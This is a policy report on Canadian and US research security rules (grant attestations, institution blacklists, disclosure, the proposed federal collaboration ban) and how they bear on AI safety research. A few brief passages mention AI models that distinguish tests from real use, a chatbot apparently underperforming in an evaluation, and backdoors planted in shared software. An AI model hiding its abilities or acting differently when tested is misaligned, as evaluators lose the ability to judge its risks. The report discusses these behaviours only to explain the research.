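# Research security rules in Canada, the US and the UK, and international AI safety research

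## What are research security rules, and what is international AI safety research?

Research security rules are conditions that governments place on research funding, partners, staff and knowledge to keep sensitive work from hostile states. Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom all have such rules, and all three countries' rules cover artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety research is work on making AI systems reliable, understandable, testable and hard to misuse. Some of this work crosses borders, and a government may want joint research on AI safety but still restrict which people and institutions its researchers can work with.

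Research security means measures to keep research from being stolen, covertly steered or passed to hostile states. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies that includes Canada, the US and the UK, agreed on a working definition in its *Common Values and Principles on Research Security and Research Integrity* (G7, 2022). The definition covers identifying risks to research from states, militaries, their proxies and criminal groups, and protecting research from interference and misappropriation. It includes cases where nobody breaks in, such as when a partner conceals a military employer. In later guidance on best practices, the G7 (2024) noted that outsiders can use entirely legal means and still hide the purpose of the work or its end user.

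Research security rules mostly concern work that is neither secret nor proprietary, typically a university project that its authors intend to publish. They are easily confused with three older ways of guarding knowledge. Classification makes information an official secret that only people with a clearance may see. Export control laws require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Company secrecy is a firm's own decision to guard information that gives it a competitive advantage. AI developers often guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

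The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) has separate programmes for research security, foreign investment screening and export controls. But a researcher has to comply with all of them at once, so any account of what the rules do has to include export licences too.

### Four points of control

A government can act on the money, the partner, the person or the knowledge.

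Under Canada's main policy for sensitive fields, a research team can receive a federal grant in a listed field, such as AI, only if it has no active affiliation with the foreign institutions that the government names. Researchers in named roles sign an attestation that they meet this condition, according to *Research Security in Canada and Foreign Jurisdictions*, a survey of such rules by the Council of Canadian Academies (CCA). The policy applies only to applicants for federal funding, so it does not cover the same work when it is funded another way.

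A blacklist is the plainest example of a rule about research partners. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at US universities, announced a plan to bar researchers from using its money for joint work with entities that the Defense Department and other agencies have listed as security risks. *The Week of July 13, 2026*, a newsletter of the American Institute of Physics (AIP), reported that the lists include many Chinese companies.

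Visa and disclosure rules apply to individuals. AIP's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* described a US rule, due to take effect that September, that caps the stay of foreign students and exchange visitors at four years unless they get an extension. Until then, they could stay for as long as their programme lasted. Universities and unions sued to stop the rule. It is an immigration rule that applies to students in every subject, but it matters for research because a doctorate often takes longer than four years. Disclosure is the more typical research security measure. Researchers tell the funder about foreign jobs, appointments and income, and the funder looks for conflicts.

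Licences restrict the sharing of knowledge itself. The European Union's export regulation covers dual-use items, meaning those useful for both civilian and military purposes, and researchers need an authorisation before sending listed software or technology out of the EU. In debates about AI, "dual-use" also covers harmful non-military uses, such as crime, and it has that wider sense in this report. The CCA notes that the EU regulation exempts information already in the public domain and basic scientific research.

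Rules often combine these points. Canada's policy uses funding to regulate affiliations, and the NSF plan uses it to regulate partnerships. All four points also leave gaps. For example, the G7 lists cyberattacks and physical access to laboratories among the main ways outsiders compromise research, but grant conditions do not stop phishing emails.

### Fundamental research and the 1985 directive

The exemption for basic science has a long history in the United States, where it usually goes by the name fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Its founding document is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which the Reagan administration issued in September 1985 as the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*.

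The worry then was the Soviet bloc, which was acquiring American technology for its armed forces. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had found that the transfer was significant and took many routes, but that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to it. The administration accepted the finding but warned that the problem could grow as government, universities and industry worked more closely together.

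Under the policy that followed, an agency decides whether work needs classification before awarding a grant. If it does, the ordinary secrecy rules apply; otherwise, nobody may restrict how researchers conduct or report the work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Scientists were relieved. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in the magazine *Physics Today*, called the directive a milestone after almost a decade of dispute. But in *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a contemporary critic argued that the text and its cover memorandum contained a loophole through which the administration could reassert control.

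The Defense Department later reaffirmed the policy in a memorandum, reproduced in *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted* from the Association of American Universities (AAU). Congress has since passed laws that limit unclassified work, which has made the directive's closing exception important. According to the AAU's summary, one of these laws denies defence funding to universities that conduct fundamental research with institutions on a Defense Department list. In January 2026 the department, by then renamed the Department of War, announced its own "Fundamental Research Security" measures in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. The 1985 exception covers bans that Congress writes into law, but a ban that an agency adopts on its own authority is harder to reconcile with the text, at least on a plain reading, because the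 directive protects the conduct of research as well as its publication.

The directive's 1985 definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research and industrial development. It covers a university paper on how a language model works, but not a company's unpublished test of its own model. This limits how much AI safety work the directive covers, because a good deal of that work happens inside companies.

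The G7 governments have tried to avoid treating openness and security as an either/or choice. In their 2021 Research Compact, they promised collaboration "as open as possible and as secure as necessary" and set up a working group on research security. A year later, that group went further and called openness and security "complementary and mutually reinforcing". Under its principles, governments should scale each measure to the likelihood and size of the risk and revise it as risks change. The G7 also warned that disproportionate measures can discourage useful collaboration and, where officials single out researchers of particular ethnicities, amount to racial profiling.

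In *Moving Past a Binary Framework*, Biggs (2026) traces the 2021 slogan to an EU pilot scheme on research data, whose version was "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". The phrase made sense for data, since one either shares a file or withholds it. Biggs argues that it misleads when governments apply it to whole collaborations, because researchers take it as a demand to give up partners, while security officials take it to mean that more closure always brings more safety. A partnership in which both sides disclose their funders and obligations can be both more open and more secure. That seems right for partners whom a government is willing to accept. Disclosure helps less when a rule forbids the partner, because it does not remove a university from a list.

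### What AI safety researchers do, and how they work together

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest current overview of the field. It covers only technical work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Four kinds of work matter most for what follows.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers can, for example, examine a model's internal activity for signs of whether it represents a statement as true or false. If the model outputs a statement that it represents internally as false, the problem is closer to dishonesty than to ignorance and needs a different remedy.

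Alignment training teaches a model to behave as people intend. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. The method also makes models perform better. This is an example of capability spillover, in which safety research also helps others build more powerful systems.

Evaluations of dangerous abilities test what harm a model could help someone do. An uplift study measures how much more a would-be attacker, such as a novice trying to make a biological weapon, can accomplish with the model than without it. Such tests have become less dependable because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A dangerous ability can therefore go unnoticed before release.

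Safeguards against misuse are meant to keep such abilities away from attackers. One method is to remove hazardous text from the data before training. The Singapore paper cites a 2025 experiment in which a model trained without text about biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it that material as a model with safeguards added after training. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because users can switch off any filter outside the model.

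These kinds of work differ in sensitivity, and a project can become more or less sensitive as it proceeds. For example, a safety evaluation may begin as a measurement and end with a list of attacks that work. The CCA's *Balancing Research Security and Open Science* (2025) advises researchers to assess sensitivity before, during and after the research.

Different rules apply to different kinds of cross-border research collaboration. Writing a paper together raises the question of who the partner is. A shared grant comes with the funder's conditions. A student or engineer who spends a year in another country's laboratory needs a visa. Giving a team in another country access to a model or computing power may require an export licence.

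*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes collaboration, in which parties pursue a goal jointly, from coordination, in which they agree on a goal but pursue it separately. It gives a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes as an example of collaboration, and a ministerial statement that 27 countries and the EU signed in Seoul as an example of coordination. Research security rules affect collaboration far more than coordination.

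The most visible international projects fall somewhere between the two. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including China. The Singapore document has contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Huawei and Alibaba as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both synthesise existing research. They show that scientists from rival countries can agree on what is known and what to study next, which is easier than building or testing something together.

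### Why officials guard AI and safety researchers want to share it

Security officials regard AI as a clear case of dual-use technology. The White House strategy lists AI and autonomy as one of three priority areas for battlefield dominance, alongside undersea warfare and space. It also includes AI among the technologies whose future is uncertain enough to catch the country by surprise. Officials complain that some foreign governments use open research to avoid the cost of doing the research themselves, then use the results for military and economic advantage.

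Evidence of misuse gives them further grounds. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Groups linked to states already use AI tools in cyber operations.

These concerns can apply to safety research too. Bucknall and colleagues, who favour cooperation, identify several risks. Joint work could advance AI capabilities, either for everyone or for a rival in particular. It could also expose secrets, since a test for knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons has to draw on such knowledge. And a partner could plant a backdoor in software that the two sides build together.

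Many safety researchers start from the fact that harm from AI crosses borders. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to twelve months. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so one country's safeguards give it little protection against a careless release elsewhere. The paper draws a comparison with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share information about air safety. Some AI work is similar. For example, a filter that removes bioweapon protocols from training data is easy to share, and no developer gains from keeping it private.

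Enemies have also shared safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that block unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

That condition is central to the dispute, and the two camps are closer on it than their rhetoric suggests. The Singapore paper exempts "areas of sensitive intellectual property" from its call for sharing. The White House accepts that mutual restraint with rivals can serve American interests, as with the bans on biological and chemical weapons. The camps disagree over how much AI safety work can be separated from the knowledge officials want to protect, and whether rules based on country, institution or field can make that separation.

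Arguments of principle will not settle that, and both sides make claims more confident than their evidence supports. The White House strategy describes American research as still open and "more secure" because of the disclosure policy that President Trump introduced in his first term, but offers no measurements in support. In *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, McKenzie (2026) reports that university and science groups warn that the NSF's current proposal, a softer version of its earlier plans, could discourage collaborations that benefit the United States, but this warning is a forecast. Biggs thinks the damage to collaboration is visible but grants that it is hard to quantify. The open empirical questions are how many researchers go elsewhere because of the rules, how much joint work never starts, and how many thefts and covert transfers the rules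 prevent.

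## What do Canada's rules require of AI researchers?

Canada has two research security policies for federal grants, and an AI project can come under both. One concerns researchers' ties to foreign institutions, and the other concerns companies that join a project as partners.

The first is the Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern (STRAC). Ministers announced it in January 2024, and it applies to grant competitions launched from 1 May 2024. Its text is in *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023), from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department. STRAC covers university grants from the three federal granting agencies (for health, natural sciences and engineering, and social sciences and humanities) and from the Canada Foundation for Innovation. It does not cover scholarships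 or fellowships. It also excludes research projects by the government's own scientists, which would include in-house work at a body such as the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

STRAC has no exemption for fundamental research. Such an exemption would cover most of what the grants pay for, since professors usually intend to publish the work. But STRAC applies only to grant applicants, whereas Canada's chemical weapons law applies to all researchers and research institutions, as the Council of Canadian Academies notes.

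### Advancing AI or only using it

An applicant starts with the list of Sensitive Technology Research Areas. The list has eleven broad categories, but it covers only research that falls under one of their sub-categories. The University of Windsor reproduces the AI sub-categories, which include "Machine learning (ML)", "Natural language processing" and "Computer vision", along with AI chips, data science and digital twins (virtual copies of physical systems). Machine learning alone covers nearly all current AI safety research.

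The policy covers a grant only if the research is in a listed area and aims to advance the technology. ISED defines advancing a technology as supporting "the generation or discovery of knowledge that contributes to progress" in its development. Research that only uses an existing technology is not covered. The Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* on STRAC gives the example of a social scientist who uses AI to sort data. If that researcher makes an advance in AI along the way, they have to report it to the funder.

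An interpretability project that tries to find where a language model represents whether a statement is true, and to build a lie detector from the result, would very probably count as advancing machine learning. It would produce new knowledge about how neural networks work, which developers could use to build more reliable models. The project's safety motive would not exempt it, because the definition depends on whether the knowledge contributes to progress in the technology, and the policy has no exception for safety work. A project that only ran published interpretability tools on a hospital's diagnostic model, to see whether it relied on patients' race, would be closer to using machine learning than advancing it.

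Evaluations are harder to classify. If a team runs an uplift study to see whether a chatbot helps novices plan a laboratory procedure, it is using an existing model to learn about people and risk, much like the social scientist in the FAQ. But if the team suspects that the chatbot is underperforming, trains it further to find the limit of its abilities, and publishes the training method, other people could use that method to get better performance from their own models. The project would then probably count as advancing AI technology.

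If a team's work starts to advance a listed technology partway through a grant, the team must tell the funder and its university, and it may not continue the sensitive part until the funder approves. If a grant pays for several projects and one of them advances a listed technology, the whole grant counts as sensitive.

These are interpretations of the definition, and officials could decide a particular case differently. The Government of Canada tells researchers to consider the intended use and possible results of their work and to lean towards caution. Researchers can also take a specific case to the Research Security Centre, an advisory office at Public Safety Canada, the federal security department. A team with no listed ties that treats its work as covered has to do little more than complete a form for each named researcher. If a member has a listed tie, whether that person can take part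 depends on how the work is classified.

### Who signs, and what counts as a tie

In a sensitive project, researchers named as applicants, co-applicants or collaborators must usually sign an attestation, although the health agency exempts collaborators. Those who sign declare that they are not affiliated with a Named Research Organization, meaning a foreign institution on the policy's second list, and receive no funding or in-kind support from one.

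ISED treats people as affiliated with any organisation where they are employed, hold an appointment or conduct research. In-kind support includes equipment, laboratory space, software and databases. The definition does not address data or code that a listed university has released publicly. AI researchers routinely download such material, so counting it as support would affect much of the field. Officials seem unlikely to intend that, but the text does not rule it out.

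Students, postdoctoral fellows and research staff without a named role do not sign anything, but they must still meet the same condition for as long as they work on the grant.

The rules apply only to current ties. A graduate of the Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the list, can join a sensitive project after leaving Harbin if they have no formal obligation to return. Someone who still holds a post there must give it up or stay off the grant. Otherwise, the whole application becomes ineligible.

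STRAC applies to each grant separately. A professor with a federal grant for sensitive research may work on a separate project with a Harbin colleague, as long as the colleague has no part in the grant's research and no access to it. STRAC also does not govern university admissions. The government says in its FAQ that excluding people from a project because of their ethnicity or country of origin is discriminatory and does not make the project more secure.

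Naming a co-author from a listed institution on a paper from a sensitive grant can breach the policy, because the government counts publication as an activity that the grant supports. Writing the paper together does not make the Canadian author an affiliate of that institution, however. There are two exceptions to the restriction on co-authors. A team may credit a former member who joined a listed institution only after doing the work and leaving the project. Members of a large international consortium may also be named as authors under the consortium's rules if they took no direct part in the grant's research.

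### The 103 named organisations

ISED's *Named Research Organizations* (2024) lists 103 organizations: 85 in China, 12 in Iran and 6 in Russia. Most of the Chinese ones are military or police institutions that few Canadian AI researchers would deal with, such as the Rocket Force Sergeant School. The entries that matter for AI are mainly universities and civilian institutes, including Beihang University, Tianjin University, the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Iran's Sharif University of Technology.

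Tsinghua University, Peking University and China's big AI companies are not on the list. Under STRAC alone, a researcher in Canada could hold a visiting post at Tsinghua and a federal grant to study language models. But ISED warns that unlisted institutions can also pose a risk and urges researchers to look into them.

ISED describes the policy as "country-agnostic". The criterion does apply to any country, since it is a connection to a military, defence or state security body that could endanger Canada, but the practical burden falls almost entirely on people with ties to China or Iran. In answers prepared for officials that August, the Government of Canada (2024) said that the first version covered only the highest-risk institutions and that later versions might well add others.

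No later version seems to have appeared. In March 2026 the University of Waterloo's *Policy on Sensitive Technology Research & Affiliations of Concern (STRAC)* page still gave the number as 103. In August OpenSanctions, a database that compiles government blacklists, showed 156 entries for the same Canadian list, but the list probably hasn't grown much. OpenSanctions was already giving some aliases their own entries in 2025, so the Rocket Force Sergeant School, for example, could appear again as "Rocket Force NCO College".

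### Checks after the award

The funders check compliance twice a year on small random samples of awarded grants, which they draw by application number without using personal information. The funder first looks for projects that applicants should have declared as sensitive. Public Safety Canada then checks whether the attestations are true. For this it receives each signatory's name, main affiliation and signing date, and the grant's title and abstract. Funders can also start a check at any time if they learn of a possible breach.

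This puts little burden on honest researchers, but it is not well suited to catching dishonest ones. Someone who conceals a post at a listed institution will also leave it off the form, and students without a named role don't submit one. Public Safety Canada can bring in other agencies that may know more, but the policy probably still works better at getting people to end open affiliations than at exposing hidden ones.

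A researcher who signs a false attestation can lose their place on the grant. The funder may also treat the false attestation as a breach of the granting agencies' code of research conduct. The funder can then withhold payments, end the grant, demand the money back or bar the researcher from federal funding, in the worst case permanently, depending on how serious and deliberate the breach was. Each person who signs is responsible for their own form, but the lead applicant must not include anyone with a known tie to a listed institution.

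The condition lasts as long as the grant. A new member has to end any ties to listed institutions before joining the team, and a member who takes a job at a listed institution has to stop work on the project at once. The lists in force on the day of the application are the ones that apply, so a later addition does not disqualify a team that already has its grant.

### Private partners and the risk form

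The National Security Guidelines for Research Partnerships, which date from July 2021, cover companies. In advice to outside research funders, the Government of Canada (2024) describes the guidelines and STRAC as complementary. A current tie to a listed institution rules out an application under STRAC, whereas under the guidelines officials weigh the risk of a partnership and can approve it if the applicants reduce that risk.

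The guidelines are compulsory only for projects that have a private-sector partner and are funded through certain programmes. The government first piloted them on Alliance grants, through which the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) supports joint work between universities and outside partners. A university team that used an Alliance grant to work with an AI company on testing the company's models would have to follow the guidelines. A Chinese AI firm not covered by STRAC could therefore still be reviewed.

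Applicants fill in a risk assessment form about the research and the partner, and propose a plan for managing any risks. The granting agency reviews the form and refers doubtful cases to Public Safety Canada. According to Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of the Funding to Build Canada’s Research Security Capacity*, the Research Security Centre then sends the file to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, the Communications Security Establishment (the signals intelligence agency), or both. The granting agency can fund the project under the applicants' plan, require extra measures, or refuse the grant if no measure would reduce the risk enough.

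ISED's *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies* (2025) gives the results for the first two reporting periods. These results cover every field of research, and ISED does not report AI separately.

| Outcome | July 2021 to March 2023 | April 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Funded on the applicants' own plan | 1,029 | 691 |
| Funded with extra measures | 1 | 9 |
| Refused on security grounds | 32 | 4 |
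| Refused on merit | 567 | 364 |
| Returned for administrative reasons | 110 | 72 |
| All applications | 1,739 | 1,140 |

The share of applications refused on security grounds fell from 1.8% to 0.4%. According to ISED, the refused applications involved sensitive research and a company with public ties to a state known to target universities and businesses.

Reviewers also raised serious concerns about a smaller share of referred applications after the pilot. During the pilot on Alliance grants, NSERC referred 3.2% of applications, and reviewers found that 68% of those might pose a risk that nothing could adequately reduce. In 2023–24 the funders referred 24 applications, about 2%, and reviewers reached the same conclusion about only four. Part of the drop is explained by a one-time biomedical fund, which accounted for ten of the 24 referrals and had no security refusals. The other 14 referrals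 were for Alliance grants, and four of 14 is still a much smaller share than in the pilot.

Applicants may have become better at identifying their risks. ISED judged that 65% of them did so accurately in the second period, up from 47%. Or researchers may have stopped proposing partnerships that were likely to fail. Officials could call that successful deterrence and critics could call it a loss, but the figures can't show which is right because they include only people who applied. Four refusals in a year are also too few to read much into the trend.

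For most applicants, delay is probably the larger burden. NSERC met its deadline for 74% of Alliance decisions that did not need a security review, but for only 14% of those that did. It has since planned to include the ten weeks a review takes in its timetable.

ISED also reports that the guidelines had no discernible effect on the diversity of successful applicants. It cites the success rate for applicants who identified as visible minorities, which rose from 59% to 70% between the two periods. But the guidelines were in force during both periods, so a comparison with the years before July 2021 would be a better test.

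### What the Sensitive Technology List adds

In February 2025 the government published another list with a confusingly similar name, the *Sensitive Technology List*. Public Safety Canada drew it up with experts from 22 departments and agencies. It covers eleven areas, including "Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Technology". The government said it would use the list for foreign investment reviews and export controls, among other things (Government of Canada, 2025).

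The government tells grant applicants to keep using the older list of research areas, which the new list does not replace. The most visible difference for AI is that the new list names generative AI, as the University of Waterloo's *Sensitive Technology List (STL)* page shows, while the older list does not. This matters little to most grant applicants, because a project to improve a language model already counts as machine learning and natural language processing. The new list is more likely to affect an AI researcher who starts a company and looks for foreign investors, or who needs a Canadian export permit.

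Officials have said they will review the research areas in light of the newer list, so generative AI could eventually get its own entry among them too. As of 27 July 2026, the Government of Canada's *Guidelines and Tools to Implement Research Security*, the official index page, announced no changes to STRAC or the partnership guidelines, but invited researchers to take part in a 2026 survey on research security.

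The government's wider security policy has changed since then. In late October, Kervin (2026) reported in *What Canada's new security policy means for innovators* on a federal plan that puts economic security at the centre of decisions about innovation. The article is about innovators, who want to know who will own the technology, but the plan may eventually change the research rules too.

### What universities object to

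Universities were fairly positive about STRAC at first. Before it, they had little more than general warnings about risky partners. Ian Milligan, who oversees research at the University of Waterloo, told University Affairs that it was "helpful to see clearly enumerated lists" (*Universities welcome clarity on national security rules*). A university can check a published list before it signs anything, but it has to guess what a secret list or a vague standard covers.

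By October 2025 the complaints had become more specific. University of Regina's *Newsline Research Security* (2025), summarizing a national conference, credited the two policies with better protection against economic espionage but also reported a "chilling effect" on international collaboration and recruitment, meaning that researchers avoid work the rules permit out of fear or uncertainty. Under STRAC, for example, a researcher might turn down a co-author from Tsinghua, which is not on the list, because Harbin is. Research security staff are well placed to notice such cases, but the newsletter reports conference participants' opinions and does not show how common the problem is.

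Public Safety Canada's evaluators found that the partnership guidelines had not reduced the number of researchers applying for grants. This is compatible with the earlier claim, because the evaluators studied the older policy and looked at grant applications. A professor can apply as often as before while dropping a foreign colleague from the team.

An expert panel of the Council of Canadian Academies published its assessment in the same month. Its main criticism is in the title of Research Money's *Canada’s approach to protecting sensitive research lacks integration and scientific evidence*. The panel found that approaches to both research security and open science differ across Canada. This makes it harder for institutions to work together, adds paperwork for researchers with grants from several agencies and, in the panel's words, "weakens the uptake of initiatives". The panel saw an opportunity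 to improve research security services with more money and better communication between intelligence agencies, researchers and university administrators.

The government had already conceded some of this. Public Safety Canada acknowledged in its evaluation that some provinces' own requirements may not fully match the federal ones. ISED said in its annual report that many researchers did not know whom to ask about the rules, and that it was talking regularly with the provinces to align policies where possible. It also pointed to the C$125 million over five years that the 2022 federal budget set aside to help universities with research security.

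That money goes to the larger research universities, 49 of which were eligible in the first round. Most small and medium-sized universities rely more on the Research Security Centre's six regional advisers. Even a university with its own security office can have a lot of work to do. The University of Calgary's *2024-25 Research Security Performance Objectives Report* records that the university's staff compiled background reports on 852 entities in one year, and it links the rising demand partly to STRAC.

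The panel's complaint about evidence is harder to answer. ISED promised to publish the results of STRAC's first year, including the random checks, in late autumn 2025. But in July 2026, the latest report on ISED's annual reports page was for 2023–24, which ended before STRAC took effect. The page therefore had no figures on how many attestations turned out to be false, or on how many researchers gave up a foreign post or left a project because of the policy.

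## What do US funding rules require, and what would the 2026 proposal change?

American research funders have no equivalent of Canada's list of sensitive fields. Most of their security rules apply to every subject, so a professor who studies deception in language models fills in the same forms as one who studies glaciers. The outcome depends on the researcher's foreign ties and on which agency awards the money. The Defense Department is the strictest of the large funders. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed banning certain foreign partners on grants from every agency. Congress has blocked that proposal until 11 December 2026.

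### Disclosure and university security programmes

The present system dates from National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump signed in January 2021, at the end of his first term. It required the agencies that fund research to collect the same kinds of information from applicants. The senior people on a project must list their appointments at home and abroad, paid or unpaid, and all other support for their research, including support in kind such as laboratory space or staff. The Biden administration kept the memorandum and wrote the guidance for implementing it.

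Because disclosure rules do not themselves ban foreign ties, a professor can hold a summer post at a foreign university and still win a grant, provided the agency sees no conflict with the work it is funding. Concealing the post is much riskier, because the agency can then reject the application, end the grant or bar the researcher from future funding. Canadian applicants in sensitive fields sign a statement that they have no tie to a listed institution, whereas American applicants describe all their ties and the funder decides whether they are acceptable. This gives US agencies more discretion and makes their decisions harder to predict.

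NSPM-33 also requires any institution that receives more than $50 million a year in federal science funding to run a research security programme. White House guidelines of July 2024 set out four parts: cybersecurity, security for foreign travel, research security training and export control training. Each agency then had to write its own plan, and universities get up to 18 months to comply from the date a plan takes effect. The standard is meant to be common, but there is no single national deadline, so a university with grants from five agencies may have five start dates. The Energy Department began to require research security training in May 2025, and the NSF followed later that year.

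### Talent programmes and the NSF's instructions

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars anyone who takes part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from serving as a senior researcher on a federal research grant. Many countries run talent programmes, which offer scientists money, laboratories or titles in return for bringing their work to the sponsoring country.

A programme is malign under the act only if it meets two conditions. First, the sponsor must reward the researcher for doing something improper, such as handing over intellectual property without permission or hiding the arrangement from a US employer. Second, the sponsor must be China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, an organisation based in one of them, or an institution or programme on a Defense Department list. A paid chair at Oxford would not be malign, even if its contract met the first condition.

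The act protects ordinary scientific exchange, including publication, conferences and open research projects. But it does not protect activities funded or organised by an institution on the Defense Department's list. Adding an institution to that list can therefore affect researchers who have never received defence funding.

The NSF gave instructions for meeting these requirements in Important Notice 149 of July 2025. Senior researchers must complete security training in the year before they apply. When they apply, and every year of the grant, they must certify that they do not belong to a malign talent programme. Universities must report large gifts and contracts from the four countries of concern. They must also be able to provide the contracts for their researchers' foreign appointments if the NSF asks for them.

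The NSF has also tested security reviews of individual proposals, starting with quantum science. Reviewers look for current foreign posts, ties that the applicant failed to disclose, and foreseeable national security uses of the work. The agency planned to extend the reviews to other critical technologies, and AI is an obvious candidate. The check for national security uses would be a problem for some safety research, such as tests of whether a model can write working malware, which have such a use by design.

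### How the Defense Department grades foreign links

Since 2023 the Defense Department has compared the disclosures of a proposal's senior researchers with a published decision matrix, which it revised in 2025. It does this for fundamental research proposals that reviewers have already judged worth funding. The matrix covers talent programmes, foreign funding, patents, and ties to institutions on government lists. For each kind of link, it lists which facts rule a proposal out, which require a remedy, which make a remedy advisable and which need no action.

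The department looks at the circumstances of each case and does not add up points, although people often call the process scoring. Suppose an AI researcher applies for defence money to detect backdoors in neural networks and still holds an unpaid visiting post at a listed Chinese university. The department would want a remedy, such as resignation from the post or a different person on the project, and would reject the proposal if there were none. If the post ended years ago, extra training or reporting might be enough. With this approach, two programme managers could reasonably settle on different remedies for the same case.

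### The longer 1286 list

The most important list comes from Section 1286 of the defence authorisation act for 2019, which requires the Department of War to name foreign institutions that engage in "problematic activities". In July 2026 the department published a new version, labelled the fiscal year 2025 update, and presented it as a way to counter unauthorised technology transfer. The list now has 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to Soldier Systems' *DoW Updates Naughty List of 130 Foreign Academic and Research Institutions*.

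The University of Illinois told its researchers that the Pentagon had made more than 25 additions to its blacklist, including Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Hangzhou Dianzi University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) reports that Fudan University was also added. Earlier versions of the list concentrated on institutions with military links, but it now includes several of China's leading civilian institutions.

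The academy may be the most consequential addition for AI. It is a national network of institutes, including the Institute of Computing Technology, which Canada lists separately. Because the United States has now listed the parent body, a cautious American university will probably assume that the listing covers every institute in the network.

A listing was once a factor in the risk review, but it now has heavier consequences. From fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, the department may not spend any money on fundamental research that involves collaboration with a listed institution, Soldier Systems reported. The Association of American Universities describes the restriction more broadly, saying it denies defence money to universities that do such research. The difference matters a great deal to someone with private funding. If a philanthropist paid for a project with Fudan on the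 reliability of language models, defence grants elsewhere on campus would be unaffected under the narrow reading, but the whole university's defence funding could be at risk under the broad one.

The Illinois notice suggests that university administrators lean toward caution. It urges researchers to use "extreme caution" before they enter, continue or expand even informal collaborations with listed institutions.

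In August the department ordered 30 universities to examine their links with the 130 institutions. It did not name the universities, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon scrutinizes US university ties to China, Russia, Iran*. Universities that did not comply risked losing federal funding (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). On 19 October the department announced that all 30 had "fully mitigated" the relationships that the audits identified and had together taken more than 80 "termination-related actions". *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026), which relays the department's release, lists seven universities that the department praised, including Penn State, Virginia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin.

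That comes to fewer than three actions per university, a small number for large research institutions. It could mean that few ties existed, or that universities had already dropped most of them. The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026) calls these actions agreements, but "termination-related action" is a vague unit and need not mean an agreement. The department gave no breakdown by field, and the announcement did not identify any knowledge that had leaked through the relationships. It therefore documents compliance without showing how much security the country gained.

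Some of the terminations were precautionary and involved organisations that were not on the list. Joseph Jewell, the department's assistant secretary for science and technology, praised institutions that went beyond "minimum compliance". Universities were thus publicly credited for giving up partnerships that the rules permitted, whereas researchers usually describe a chilling effect as an accident of unclear rules. The College Fix noted that higher education groups had opposed the audits.

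The list may grow again. Five days before the results came out, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to the defence secretary asking for a longer one (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions*, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper China Daily has argued against expanding the list. *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) quotes experts who expect the additions to damage academic ties and substantially harm American research. Beijing has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but American university groups have made similar predictions.

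### The ban in the proposed grant rule

The spending ban tied to the 1286 list applies only to defence money. On 29 May 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, proposed a ban that would cover every agency. The ban on "covered foreign collaborations" is proposed section 200.220 of *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), a rewrite of the rulebook for federal grants. The document fills more than a hundred pages of the Federal Register, and most of it deals with other matters, from diversity programmes to drones.

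Under that section, a university or other recipient could not spend federal funds on any collaboration, agreement or other activity involving a covered foreign country or entity, whether it had two participants or more. The same would apply to subrecipients, which are organisations that receive part of the grant from the main recipient.

The section has no exemption for fundamental research and no list of sensitive fields, so even a study of medieval poetry would fall under it if it involved a covered partner. It also doesn't define "collaboration". Joint experiments and papers would presumably count, but it is less clear whether answering a Chinese laboratory's questions about a published dataset would, or accepting its correction to shared code. Canada's government has published detailed answers to such questions, and American universities would need something similar.

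The proposed ban covers any country that a statute, executive order or other federal law designates in one of three ways. The proposal does not name the countries, and readers can arrive at quite different lists.

The first designation is "foreign adversary". Every version of the list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the version in a Commerce Department regulation also includes Cuba.

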